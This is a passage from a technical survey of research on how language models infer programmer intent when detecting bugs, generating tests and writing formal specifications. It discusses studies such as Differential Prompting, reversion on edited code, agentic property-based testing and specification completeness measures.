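A failing test counted as correct only if it expected the right output. A test that expects `gcd(12, 20)` to be 2 fails on the faulty function, but it would also fail on a repaired version.

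GPT-3.5's 6.8% is low mostly because it attempted few repairs. In 89.2% of these runs, it answered that it found no bug. The score is therefore weaker evidence of poor repair ability than it appears. The comparison would have been fairer if GPT-3.5 had been told to write a corrected version without first being asked whether one was necessary.

GPT-3.5 seemed to have the opposite habit when asked for failing tests. For 36 of the 40 *corrected* programs, it gave a wrong test in all ten runs. Both procedures began by asking whether the program had a bug, so it is hard to explain why the answers differed so much. The difference suggests that GPT-3.5 was very unreliable at judging whether a bug existed.

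Differential Prompting was far more reliable in this respect. It produced wrong tests for only two of the corrected programs, and 98.0% of the tests it reported for faulty programs were correct. It found at least one correct failing test for 37 of the 40 faulty programs.

The method missed some bugs for reasons unrelated to intent. The bug in the depth-first search program shows up only if the input graph contains a cycle, a path that leads back to where it started. GPT-3.5 didn't always propose such a graph, and the method succeeded in only three of ten runs.

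### Reference versions that share an error

Using two reference versions protects against independent errors. If one mishandles a case, the other probably doesn't, so their outputs differ and the tool discards the input. But both versions come from the same description, so their agreement isn't evidence that the description is right.

One QuixBugs program should find the longest run of consecutive characters shared by two strings. GPT-3.5 often described it as finding the longest set of common characters, without saying that they had to be consecutive. The reference versions it then wrote often solved a well-known related problem that allows gaps, and 18 of 20 were bad. When Li and colleagues supplied the documented purpose, all 20 were good, so GPT-3.5 could write the program when told what it was for.

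That program was one of three for which GPT-3.5 rarely inferred the right intent. Its descriptions of these three often matched what the faulty code did. Reference versions written from such descriptions tend to repeat the fault, so comparing them with the original doesn't expose it. This probably explains why wrong descriptions led mostly to missed bugs and only occasionally to false alarms.

The `median` function could easily lead to the opposite error. If the description were just "median", both reference versions would probably compute the textbook median, and the tool would report a bug. With the invented figures used earlier, that report would be a false alarm 64% of the time. Adding a third or fourth reference version written from the same description would not help.

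QuixBugs can hardly reveal this problem, because its programs have documented purposes and most of them resemble a single famous algorithm. The wrong letter in `gcd` is almost no evidence of the intent, whereas the missing branch for even-length lists in `median` is the main evidence for one intention over the other. A model that overlooks small departures from a familiar program will therefore infer intent well when the departure is a mistake and badly when it is deliberate.

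### Newer and harder programs

QuixBugs dates from 2017 and GPT-3.5's training text ran to September 2021, so the model may have seen the programs and their corrections. Familiarity would raise scores for Differential Prompting and could even lower them for direct requests, because a model that had memorised the correct `gcd` could describe it and write perfect reference versions while still overlooking the wrong letter. The poor scores for direct requests therefore don't convincingly support Li and colleagues' view that familiarity had little effect.

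Their other check avoids some of this difficulty. They took seven problems from a November 2022 beginners' contest on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, and chose one faulty and one corrected submission for each. Differential Prompting found correct failing tests in 41.0% of runs, compared with 7.0% for direct requests. On the three easiest problems, the figures were 66.7% and 16.7%. This implies that Differential Prompting succeeded in only about 22% of runs on the other four, where GPT-3.5 was also worse at describing the intent. Differential Prompting gave wrong tests for one of the seven corrected programs, while direct requests did so for all seven.

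Three easy programs are not much evidence that the method works on new code. A new contest problem can also require an old computation, especially if it is meant for beginners. Every program in both collections also had fewer than 100 lines. Li and colleagues suggest splitting larger programs into small pieces, but a piece may make sense only in the context of the rest of the system. A description of a few sentences also leaves out more as the code gets more complicated.

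*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (2024) presents a later method, AID, for finding bugs in programs that look right and pass their existing tests. AID did better than Differential Prompting on difficult programs with complex logic, but in this comparison Differential Prompting was given the written specification instead of inferring the intent itself. The comparison therefore measures how well the two methods generate programs and inputs when given a program's purpose, which is the easier half of the problem when there is no written specification.

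### Running the program that should have been there

Overlooking a bug also affects a model's predictions of what a program does. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected incorrect programs that were written by language models and passed a weak check. In one collection, for instance, a program had to pass at least a tenth of a demanding set of tests. They then showed a model the program and an input, without the task description, and asked for the output.

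On inputs where the wrong program and a correct one give different outputs, CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 often predicted the correct program's output, although they had been shown only the wrong program. Sometimes they predicted it more often than the output the wrong program actually gives. GPT-4 made this mistake much less often, but it too was less accurate on these inputs than on inputs where the bug made no difference.

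One of GPT-4's mistakes shows that writing out the steps does not always prevent this. The function `correct_bracketing` should check that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The faulty version begins:

```python
def correct_bracketing(brackets: str):
    if ")" in brackets:
        return False
```

It therefore returns `False` for any string with a closing bracket, including `()`. GPT-4 identified the closing bracket but concluded that the condition did not apply because the bracket came after an opening one. That is a sensible rule for checking brackets, but it isn't in the code. GPT-4 could have inferred the function's purpose from its name, the remaining lines, or both.

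Gu and colleagues also gave the models the task description and asked whether each program was correct. Half of the programs were, so guessing would score 50%. The three weaker models scored about 60%, mainly because they accepted too many wrong programs, and GPT-4 scored about 80%. GPT-4 sometimes identified a bug but accepted the program anyway. In one case, it identified that a function meant to deal with consonants ignored capital letters, but misjudged the intent by assuming that capitals might not matter. The program failed one of the examples in the task description.

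Gu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how easily a model can solve a task and how well it judges programs written for that task. This could be because familiarity with a task has two opposing effects. It gives the model a clearer idea of the correct program, but it also makes the model more likely to mistake a buggy program for the correct one.

The researchers then told CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder that their programs were wrong and asked the models to repair them. For most tasks, the models were less likely to succeed at a repair than at writing a program from scratch. This fits the approach of Differential Prompting, which sets the faulty code aside and starts again from its purpose. But the bugs in this study came from language models, and Gu and colleagues caution that human mistakes may be different. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only part of their material.

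### Completing code that already contains a bug

A programmer who uses code completion gives the model an unfinished function, which may already contain a mistake. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recreated this situation using correct solutions to HumanEval exercises. They reversed one operator in each solution, for example changing a plus to a minus, and cut the solution off at a later line. They then gave the model this beginning and a description of the task.

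In one exercise, a function must report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, given a list of deposits and withdrawals. The altered beginning subtracts each entry from the balance instead of adding it. If a model continues with the usual check for a balance below zero, the function reports a negative balance at the first deposit. The model could still make the function correct by checking whether the balance is *above* zero, since the subtraction has reversed the balance's sign.

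Dinh and colleagues called the reversed operator a *potential bug*, because whether it does any harm depends on what follows. In practice it nearly always did. The table gives the range of success rates for four models, the largest with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model):

| What the model received with the description | HumanEval exercises | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
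| A correct beginning | 41.1–54.9% | 24.1–37.8% |
| A beginning with a potential bug | 0.5–3.1% | 1.2–4.3% |
| No solution code to continue | 3.9–9.3% | 2.9–8.6% |

The bugs in the contest problems were real mistakes, found by comparing a programmer's rejected submission with their later accepted one. In both collections, the models did worse when given buggy starting code than when given none.

The researchers found that in 90% of their best model's failures, its usual completions hadn't changed in response to the altered operator. The description stated the intent, so finding it was not the problem. The model wrote an ending that would have suited the intended program, but the program it was completing was different.

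The test is harsh because the models could only add code, not correct an earlier line. A programmer would usually prefer a tool that pointed to the minus sign. Dinh and colleagues tried something close to this. They scored each existing token by how much less probable it was than the model's most probable token at that position, rewrote the line containing the token with the largest gap, and then completed the function. For their best model on the HumanEval exercises, success rose from 3.1% to 24.9%. Token probabilities therefore held some information about where the bug was, even though ordinary completions did not make use of it.

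When the beginning was correct, the repair step lowered the same model's success from 54.9% to 49.6%, because it sometimes rewrote lines that were fine. An improbable line may be a mistake, but the programmer may also have wanted something unusual.

Dinh and colleagues found that a model's answer can stay the same after a tiny change that should alter it. They compare this with research on *adversarial examples*, where a model changes its answer because of a tiny change that should make no difference. Some models had both faults when researchers renamed identifiers.

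### Reversion in reasoning models

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and models trained to reason at length have since done much better at reading small changes in code. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. They had GPT-4o write 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, and then made one small edit to each, such as changing `<` to `<=` or 1 to 0. They kept only edits that changed the output for the input they used.

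Each model had to predict the output of the edited function. Yang and colleagues called it a *reversion* when the model gave the output of the original function instead, which it had not seen in that request. Results for six of the models were:

| Model | Released | Original predicted correctly | Edited version predicted correctly | Reversion on the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | November 2023 | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% |
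| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | November 2024 | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 100.0% | 95.7% | 3.0% |

(The reversion figures leave out functions that return only true or false, where every wrong answer would count as a reversion.)

DeepSeek-Coder gave the original's output more often than the right one. The last three models, which their developers had trained to reason at length, rarely gave the original's output. That training seems to have made the difference, although the models also differ in other ways. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen2.5-Coder and QwQ come from the same company and are equally large. Writing out the steps doesn't explain it either, because the researchers had the older models do that too.

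Yang and colleagues repeated the test with functions that a program had assembled at random from basic list operations. Nobody is likely to have written these functions before. The older models found them difficult but did about equally well on the original and edited versions, and no model reverted more than 7.6% of the time. So the edits caused trouble when they altered a program the model already knew, and were not especially hard to read otherwise. This is better evidence for the effect of familiarity than Li and colleagues had.

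In another experiment, the models received both versions of a function, without being told that one was an edited copy, and chose the one whose output they were more confident about predicting. With the common list functions, o3-mini chose the original 97.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 95.0%. With the random functions, both chose it about half the time. These models still recognise the usual version of a program, but that familiarity no longer stops them from working out what an unusual version does.

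These two abilities are close to what a bug finder needs, since recognising the usual version of a function gives a clue to its intent, and reading the code accurately shows what it does. But Yang and colleagues never asked the models what the edited functions were for, so their results don't show that a model will use both abilities in a single task.

The near-perfect scores also come from short programs and requests for one particular output. On programming-contest solutions of up to 800 characters, the reasoning models again lost only a little accuracy after the edits. But a correct output does not guarantee that a model read the code correctly. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports that models sometimes reached the right output through faulty reasoning, and that even leading commercial models gave unstable predictions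 after edits that did not change a program's meaning. o3-mini, which never reverted in this test, lost 28 points when Lam and colleagues inserted false hints.

### Tests for altered programs in 2026

A model asked to write tests has to work out the expected output for every input it invents, though this isn't stated in the request. The effect persisted on this task into 2026. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 22,374 altered versions of short Java and Python programs.

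They began with programs for which a model had already written tests that all passed, then altered each program in up to 14 ways. Five kinds of edit changed the program's meaning, usually in a single line, and nine preserved it. In a new session, the model received one altered version and had to write tests that would pass on it.

One of the programs reads a number *n*, then reads *n* strings and counts the distinct ones. Haroon and colleagues changed the loop to read only *n* − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected answer of 10. The altered program ignores the last string and prints 9, so the test failed.

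The models wrote 119,163 tests for programs whose meaning an edit had changed, and 23,977 of them, about one in five, failed. When the researchers ran these failing tests on the original programs, 23,737 (99%) passed, so almost all of them expected what the program did before the edit. If the models had noticed the edits and then miscalculated, many of the failing tests would have expected some third answer and failed on the original programs too.

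The study's average pass rates are harder to interpret than its counts of individual tests, and are weaker evidence. Haroon and colleagues report an average pass rate of 66.5% after edits that changed the meaning, which is lower than the 80% implied by the counts. The average also fell to 78.9% after edits that didn't change the program's behaviour. Yet only 240 of the tests for meaning-changing edits also failed on the original program, so the models seldom wrote tests that were wrong for both versions. Perhaps some sets of tests failed to run and pulled the averages down. The averages may also have fallen partly because the researchers kept only programs on which a model's first attempt was perfect, and a second attempt at the same unaltered program might not have been.

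The size of an edit seems to have affected the tests more than its meaning did. Edits that changed the program's behaviour, such as a new loop limit, altered one line on average, and 29.3% of the tests then exercised the same lines of code as tests in the original set. Harmless edits, such as a redundant block of code, altered 2.4 lines on average, and only 18.1% of the tests then matched the original set in this way.

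Newer or larger models did not always do better. After edits that changed the meaning, the average pass rate was 82.9% for GPT-5 Mini and 56.2% for GPT-5.2. (The paper's list of models has GPT-5 where its discussion has GPT-5 Mini.) Haroon and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 relied too heavily on memorised programs. The gap may instead arise because the models reasoned for different lengths of time before answering, but the paper doesn't give the settings for this. Reasoning models did much better in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so this difference could be important.

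### An overlooked edit or a suspected mistake?

Haroon and colleagues treat every edit as a new requirement. In their example, the last string might be a marker that the program should ignore. By this standard, a test that expects 10 is wrong. But GPT-5.2 could not have inferred the new requirement, and most programmers who saw a program read *n* and then loop *n* − 1 times would suspect a mistake. Li and colleagues assumed the opposite about their faulty programs. They would have counted the same test as a success, because it fails on the altered code and matches what the original programmer wanted.

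GPT-5.2 also doesn't need to have memorised this program to expect 10. Many contest programs begin by reading the number of items that follow, so the rest of the code is enough to suggest what the loop should do. Under the error model described earlier, a slip in the loop limit is fairly probable, and few programmers intend to ignore the last item.

The models were told to write tests that pass on the code provided, so the failing tests do count against them. A model that noticed the unusual limit could have written a test expecting 9 and added a comment questioning the limit. A test that expects 10, with no comment, could come from a model that missed the edit or from one that took it for a bug. The failing tests alone can't distinguish these explanations, but asking the model to predict the output for the same ten strings might. If it answered 9, it could read the loop correctly and may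 have been testing for the intent it inferred, whereas an answer of 10 would mean it had probably missed the edit.

Either explanation leads to the same next step for someone using the tests. Running the test shows that the program prints 9, while the model gave 10 as the expected output. The programmer can then say whether the last string was supposed to count.

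## Turning inferred intent into checkable properties

A guess such as "this function returns the median" is hard to refute, because a reader who believes it can reinterpret it to fit whatever the code does. It is more useful as a condition that can fail, such as "for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the function must return 2.5". The function, `median`, returns 3 for that list, so either the code or the guess is wrong, and the programmer has a specific case to examine.

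*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of a bug that an English description can hide. A function that merges overlapping intervals sorts them by where they end, when it should sort them by where they start. A model might describe this step as "the intervals should be sorted before merging", and a reader could easily accept that because the function does sort them. The same expectation can also be written as an *assertion*, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. Here the condition is that no interval starts before the one preceding it in the list. For the intervals 10–20 and 1–100, the assertion fails. Without it, the function would return the single interval 10–100 and silently lose everything from 1 to 10.

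### Two checks for the median

A postcondition for `median` could require that at least half of the values are no larger than the result, and at least half are no smaller:

```python
def check_median(values, result):
    assert 2 * sum(v <= result for v in values) >= len(values)
    assert 2 * sum(v >= result for v in values) >= len(values)
```

This would catch a programmer who forgot to sort the list. But the textbook median and the upper median both satisfy it for every non-empty list, so it can't help with the question of which one the programmer wanted. That takes a condition on which the two differ, such as the earlier rule that flipping the sign of every number should flip the sign of the median. As a property-based test, it looks like this:

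```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_sign_flip(values):
    assert median([-v for v in values]) == -median(values)
```

Hypothesis is a Python library for such tests. When a generated list breaks the rule, Hypothesis looks for a smaller list that also breaks it. Here it would probably end with a list like `[0, 1]`. The function returns 1 for that list but 0 for `[0, -1]`. The rule compares two runs of the function, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either.

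The setting `min_size=1` is also a guess about intent. It excludes the empty list, on which `median` crashes, and so assumes that callers should never pass one.

### Soundness and completeness

A condition is *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects wrong behaviour, and it can fail at either. A condition that is always true is sound but useless because it also accepts every mistake, while one that is always false is complete but rejects every correct answer.

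Judging either quality requires knowing what the user wanted, and Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that only the user can settle that. He recommends an approximation based on tests. Let *T* be a set of pairs (*i*, *o*), each consisting of an input and its correct output. A specification *S* is sound with respect to *T* if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, one replaces each *o* with altered outputs *o′* and counts how many *S* rejects:

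completeness = (altered pairs (i, o′) that S rejects) / (all altered pairs)

The measure doesn't require an implementation, so it can assess a specification before anyone writes the code. Completeness is a fraction because some inputs have several acceptable outputs, and an altered output may be one of them.

Lahiri's example is a function that finds the common elements of two arrays. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in *verifier*, which tries to prove that code meets its specification for every possible input. The specification's two conditions were that every element of the result occurs in both arrays and that no element occurs in the result twice. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong".

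The specification is sound but not complete, because an empty result satisfies it. For the arrays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer contains 2 and 3, but the specification also accepts 2 alone. Changing one symbol fixes this, so that "if an element is in the result, then it is in both arrays" becomes "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays".

Lahiri introduced the measure in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), using three tests per problem and up to five altered outputs per test. Specifications that people had labelled strong generally scored above 0.66, and weak ones scored below. One weak specification, for a function that counts certain substrings, required only that the count not be negative. The automatic check also found three wrong labels and two specifications with copying errors, all of which the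 human reviewers had missed.

A high completeness score can still be misleading. Suppose the programmer wants the textbook median, and the tests are `[1, 2, 3, 4]` with output 2.5 and `[1, 2, 9]` with output 2. Adding or subtracting 1 or 2 from each output gives eight wrong answers. `check_median` rejects all of them, so it gets a perfect completeness score of 1.0, but it accepts 3 for the first list, which is the wrong answer the existing code returns. Lahiri stresses that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes people actually make, which these eight do not.

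### Postconditions from written descriptions

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues tested whether such conditions find real bugs. They used Defects4J, a collection of bugs from large Java projects. In the best results, at least one of ten generated postconditions was consistent with the project's tests for about 75% of functions. The postconditions distinguished faulty from corrected code for 64 bugs, about one in eight. Daikon, the tool that uses Ernst and colleagues' method to infer rules from recorded runs, had missed some of these bugs.

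One of the bugs was in a mathematics library, where a method that should return a line with its direction reversed lost some of the line's numerical precision. GPT-4 wrote several postconditions that caught the bug.

In this study, the model started from a natural-language description, such as the comment that documents a method, and wrote a postcondition from it. The postcondition catches a bug when the comment and the code disagree. The result is therefore good evidence that models can turn a stated intention into a condition, but almost no evidence that they can recover an unstated intention from faulty code. Le-Anh and colleagues describe the method as inferring postconditions from source code, which could mislead readers. The `median` function has no comment, so this method would have little to work from except its name.

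### A testing agent that looks for claims

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had a model look for the evidence of intent itself. They wrote a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can read files and run commands. Using the model Claude Opus 4.1, the agent went through six steps:

1. It determines whether its target is a function, a file or a *module*, which is a unit of related Python code.
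2. It reads the documentation, the source code and other relevant files.
3. It proposes properties that it has evidence for, and checks how other code calls the target to learn which inputs to expect.
4. It writes the properties as Hypothesis tests.
5. It runs the tests and judges each failure. If the failure looks like a false alarm, it revises the test.
6. It reports the remaining failures, with the failing input, a short script that reproduces the problem, and sometimes a proposed repair.

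The prompt's most important restriction is "Only test properties that the code is explicitly claiming to have". The claim can come from a docstring, a comment, or the way other code uses the function. When a test fails, the agent must check again that the property was actually claimed. For example, an unsorted list is a bug if the docstring says the list will be sorted, but a failure is a false alarm if the agent assumed a mathematical property that nobody had claimed. The agent must also check whether the failing input is realistic and whether callers already prevent it.

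Under this rule, the agent should probably skip the sign-flip test for `median`, since the function has no docstring and its name alone is not acceptable evidence. If a docstring mentioned averaging the two middle values, the test would be fair. The rule misses some real bugs in order to avoid false alarms that come from the model's general expectations about functions with familiar names.

The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages. Thirty of the packages were well-known ones chosen by hand, and the other 70 were drawn at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent produced 984 bug reports at a cost of $5.56 each.

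Maaz and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 score the reports, then drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two of the researchers judged them independently, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 56% were valid bugs and that 32% were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. With 50 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the valid share runs from 42% to 70%. The valid share among all 984 reports is probably somewhat lower than the sample suggests, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth.

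After revising the scoring rules, they reviewed all 21 reports with the top score. Eighteen were valid, and 17 of those were worth reporting. The model could therefore pick out a small group of much more reliable reports, although this is little evidence about the reliability of the other 963.

The two reviewers' initial agreement was only κ = 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If this figure refers to whether the reports were valid, and each reviewer accepted about 56% of them, the reviewers agreed on roughly two-thirds of the reports, compared with about half by chance. Each report came with a script for reproducing the problem, so they presumably disagreed less about what the code did than about whether that behavior was wrong. Neither reviewer was a maintainer of the packages, and the final figures depend on their consensus.

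Of the five reports that the researchers sent to maintainers, three led to accepted repairs. One of these concerned a function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud. The function was supposed to split a dictionary (a table of names and values) into chunks, but it returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent's property was that the chunks together should make up the original dictionary. It is hard to imagine a programmer wanting anything else, so the intent was easy to infer. The researchers submitted a repair for the fourth report, while the maintainers of the package in the fifth said that its `easter()` function behaved as intended. A report on `LookupDict` in another package had the same problem, and a later section discusses both.

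### Negative samples from NumPy

The third accepted repair was to NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. Its function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, also called the inverse Gaussian. According to the documentation, the caller must supply a positive mean.

The agent inferred that the function should never return a negative sample, because the Wald distribution is defined only over positive numbers. The passages it cited don't mention the sign of the samples, so a "claimed" property here includes what follows from a technical term in the documentation. That is reasonable for a Wald sample, because the definition settles the sign. The word "median" in a docstring would be weaker evidence against returning the upper median, because programmers use more than one kind of median.

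The agent's test used means between 10⁸ and 10¹⁵ and scales between 0.1 and 10. It drew 1,000 samples for each combination and checked that none was negative. The test failed for a mean of 10⁸ and a scale of about 1.1 because of *catastrophic cancellation*, a loss of accuracy that happens when a program subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. Computers store such numbers with limited precision, so the rounding error can be larger than the true difference and turn a small positive answer negative.

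A test with ordinary values of the mean might well have missed this. The inputs are extreme, but the documentation only requires the mean to be positive, so the agent had reason to treat the result as a bug, and NumPy's maintainers agreed.

The agent was less careful in proposing a repair. It suggested either redrawing any negative sample or replacing it with zero, although it had just explained in its report that samples must be strictly positive. The agent's test allowed zero, so the second repair would have passed. The property was sound and strong enough to find the bug, but not complete enough to check every repair.

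### Tests based on documentation

Maaz and colleagues could count how many reports were valid, but not how many bugs the agent missed, because nobody knows how many bugs the 100 packages contain. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures missed bugs by planting them. Its 100 problems contain 365 bugs spread over 40 Python libraries. Each bug breaks a documented rule, but the library's existing tests don't catch it. An agent receives the faulty library and its documentation, but no description of the bugs. It gets credit for a bug if one of its tests fails on the faulty library and passes after the researchers remove only that bug.

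When the prompt asked for property-based tests covering the documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most bugs, 83.4% on average. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the weakest model tested found 42.1%. When asked more openly to write a failing test, Opus 4.8 found only 39.3%. It exposed at least one bug in nearly every problem and then usually stopped. A low score can therefore mean that an agent took the request literally rather than that it failed to infer the intended rules.

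The researchers also examined a sample of failures. With the property-based prompt, which told agents to test documented rules, 62% of the sampled failures came from not reaching the right inputs, and fewer came from errors about the rule itself. Some tests discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and others never generated them. Suppose a sorting function drops repeated values. A test that compares the elements before and after sorting checks the right property, but it can't find the bug if it excludes lists with repeats. With the open request, the most common failure was a wrong expected value (59%).

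Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, applied Maaz and colleagues' agent to ten larger programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. Using Claude Opus 5, they filed 180 bug reports. By publication, maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet ruled on 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Of the reports, 24 concerned crashes or similar failures. The rest concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only with an oracle.

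One test concerned cronie, which runs jobs at scheduled times. In a schedule, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day, starting with Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the rules in the manual and compared it with cronie's own list of upcoming times. For a period beginning on a Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday, which the rules exclude. The Python model is a reference version that the agent based on the manual instead of on a guess about the code.

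The agent took the property from documentation in 78% of its tests and from code in 14%. These shares are rough because one language model assigned the labels and a second checked only a sample of them, with moderate agreement about the sources (κ = 0.49).

The small number of rejections reflects filtering by another agent and checks by the researchers, who read and reproduced every candidate before reporting it. False alarms were common before filtering. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered test failures, only nine were real bugs. Some documented rules were hard to test because the program didn't show the relevant behaviour. For example, cronie doesn't show whether it has read a line as a job or as a setting. The agent got around this by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and adding the line in question to see whether cronie reported an error.

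### What the comparison leaves open

The 83% from PBT-Bench is the share of planted bugs that an agent found, while the 56% from Maaz and colleagues is the share of an agent's reports that two reviewers accepted. These measure different abilities, since an agent could find 83% of the bugs in a library and still be wrong in half of its reports. The studies also used different models, code and kinds of bug, so we can't use the gap between the percentages to tell how much good documentation helps.

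They do support the more limited conclusion that when someone has written down the intended rule, the better agents can usually turn it into a test that catches a violation. On real packages, where the evidence of intent ranged from an explicit promise to the meaning of a technical term, reviewers found a large share of the reports unconvincing. One reason may be that an oddity in a real package can be intentional, unlike a planted bug.

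Neither study measured how well a model recovers intent that nobody wrote down. Jing and colleagues excluded such cases when choosing bugs, and Maaz and colleagues told their agent not to test properties that lacked evidence. Naziri and colleagues come closer, since 14% of their properties came from code, but they don't report how many of the confirmed bugs came from tests of those properties. As with calibration, a direct test would need functions whose programmers had said what they wanted, but here the functions should be undocumented and some should behave strangely on purpose. An agent that declined to judge `median` on such a test would lose points, even though asking the programmer is probably the best response.

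### SpecRover

Inferred intent can also guide a repair. *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) starts with a GitHub issue, which is a public report of a problem or a request for a change. It searches the project's code in several rounds, inferring from the project's structure and behaviour what the relevant parts are supposed to do. It then uses the inferred intent to write a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. A separate reviewer agent examines the patch and provides a measure of confidence, so that a developer can decide how closely to check it.

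Suppose someone reports that `median` returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and should return 2.5. The report is strong evidence of what that person wanted, and it would give a system like SpecRover a specific behavior to repair. But that person may not be the programmer, and other parts of the project may depend on `median` returning an element of the list, which is a good reason to search the surrounding code before writing a patch.

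Le-Anh and colleagues note that the descriptions SpecRover infers are not executable assertions. The reviewer agent can reject a patch, but the descriptions can't be run and fail on their own, as `check_median` can. Another system, *AfterVibe* (2026), infers intent from a developer's conversation with a coding agent and the resulting code changes. It writes the specification in English and checks it by regenerating the code, much like the round trips described earlier. A conversation may contain requirements that never reach the code or its comments, but most existing code has no such record.

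### Checking generated specifications

A verifier can accept a generated specification that requires nothing, because it only proves that the code and the specification agree. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted, nearly all of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% had postconditions that scored at least 0.75 for both soundness and completeness on a measure similar to Lahiri's.

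One specification was for a method that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. Its postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would have satisfied it. Its *precondition*, a condition on the allowed inputs, excluded a plus sign even though the method handles one correctly. The verifier approved the specification even though the postcondition was too loose and the precondition too strict.

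Misu and colleagues therefore gave coding agents separate scores for the soundness and completeness of each part. With this feedback, OpenAI's Codex wrote adequate postconditions for 75% of the tasks in one collection, up from 60%, and for 41% in a harder one, up from 25%. Two other agents improved less, and they produced fewer specifications that the verifier could prove than they had without it. Stronger specifications are harder to prove, and some of the earlier ones had been provable because they claimed very little.

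Several other studies use deliberately wrong behaviour to expose weak specifications. In *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a specification passes only if it accepts every valid test and rejects every invalid one. *MutDafny* (2025), by Amaral, Mendes and Campos, alters the program instead of its outputs. If the verifier still accepts a program after a change that matters, the specification probably leaves something out. Le-Anh and colleagues tried a similar test on assertions inside functions. Assertions from the largest model they prompted scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs but only 0.26 for rejecting faulty ones. A typical weak assertion would be that a list's length is at least zero, which is true of any list.

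Success rates vary widely between studies. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports valid specifications for 36.0% of its problems when it pools the best results from several models, compared with 30.5% for specifications written by people. Since the human specifications did no better, the low figures may partly reflect a strict standard. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the generated conditions were logically equivalent to an expert's for 106 of 110 programs. The model had to try again whenever the verifier accepted an output that a test marked as wrong, so the tests supplied much of the intent that a reader of undocumented code would have to infer.

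Misu and colleagues' scores also don't measure whether a specification matches what the programmer wanted, because the correct outputs came from running each method. They also renamed every method `solve` so that models couldn't rely on its name. This is a sensible way to measure how fully a specification describes working code. But running `median` on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 would give 3 as the correct output. A specification that required the upper median could then get a perfect score, and one that required the textbook median would count as unsound, regardless of which the programmer wanted.

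## When the model takes behaviour for intent

Someone who runs `median` on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and records 3 as the correct output is treating the function's behaviour as its intent. A language model can make the same mistake just by reading code. The `StringUtils.equals` function in the Java library Commons Lang should report whether two pieces of text contain the same characters. Java can store text in several types of object, such as a `String` or a `StringBuilder`, and the function should ignore the type. A faulty version returned false when it compared "abc" stored as a `String` with "abc" stored as a `StringBuilder`.

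In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) describe a model that wrote tests for this version, including one that expected the two texts to be unequal. This is a fault-enforcing test, since it will fail once somebody repairs the code. Unlike the models that overlook a bug, this one read the code accurately but wrongly assumed that the programmer intended what the code does.

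### Wrong inference and selection by passing

The procedure around the model can also produce fault-enforcing tests. Many test-generation tools run each new test on the code they received, and if the test fails, the tool discards it or has the model revise it until it passes. This makes sense for *regression testing*, which checks that later changes don't alter behaviour that was already right. But if the code is faulty, this procedure removes every test that would have revealed the fault.

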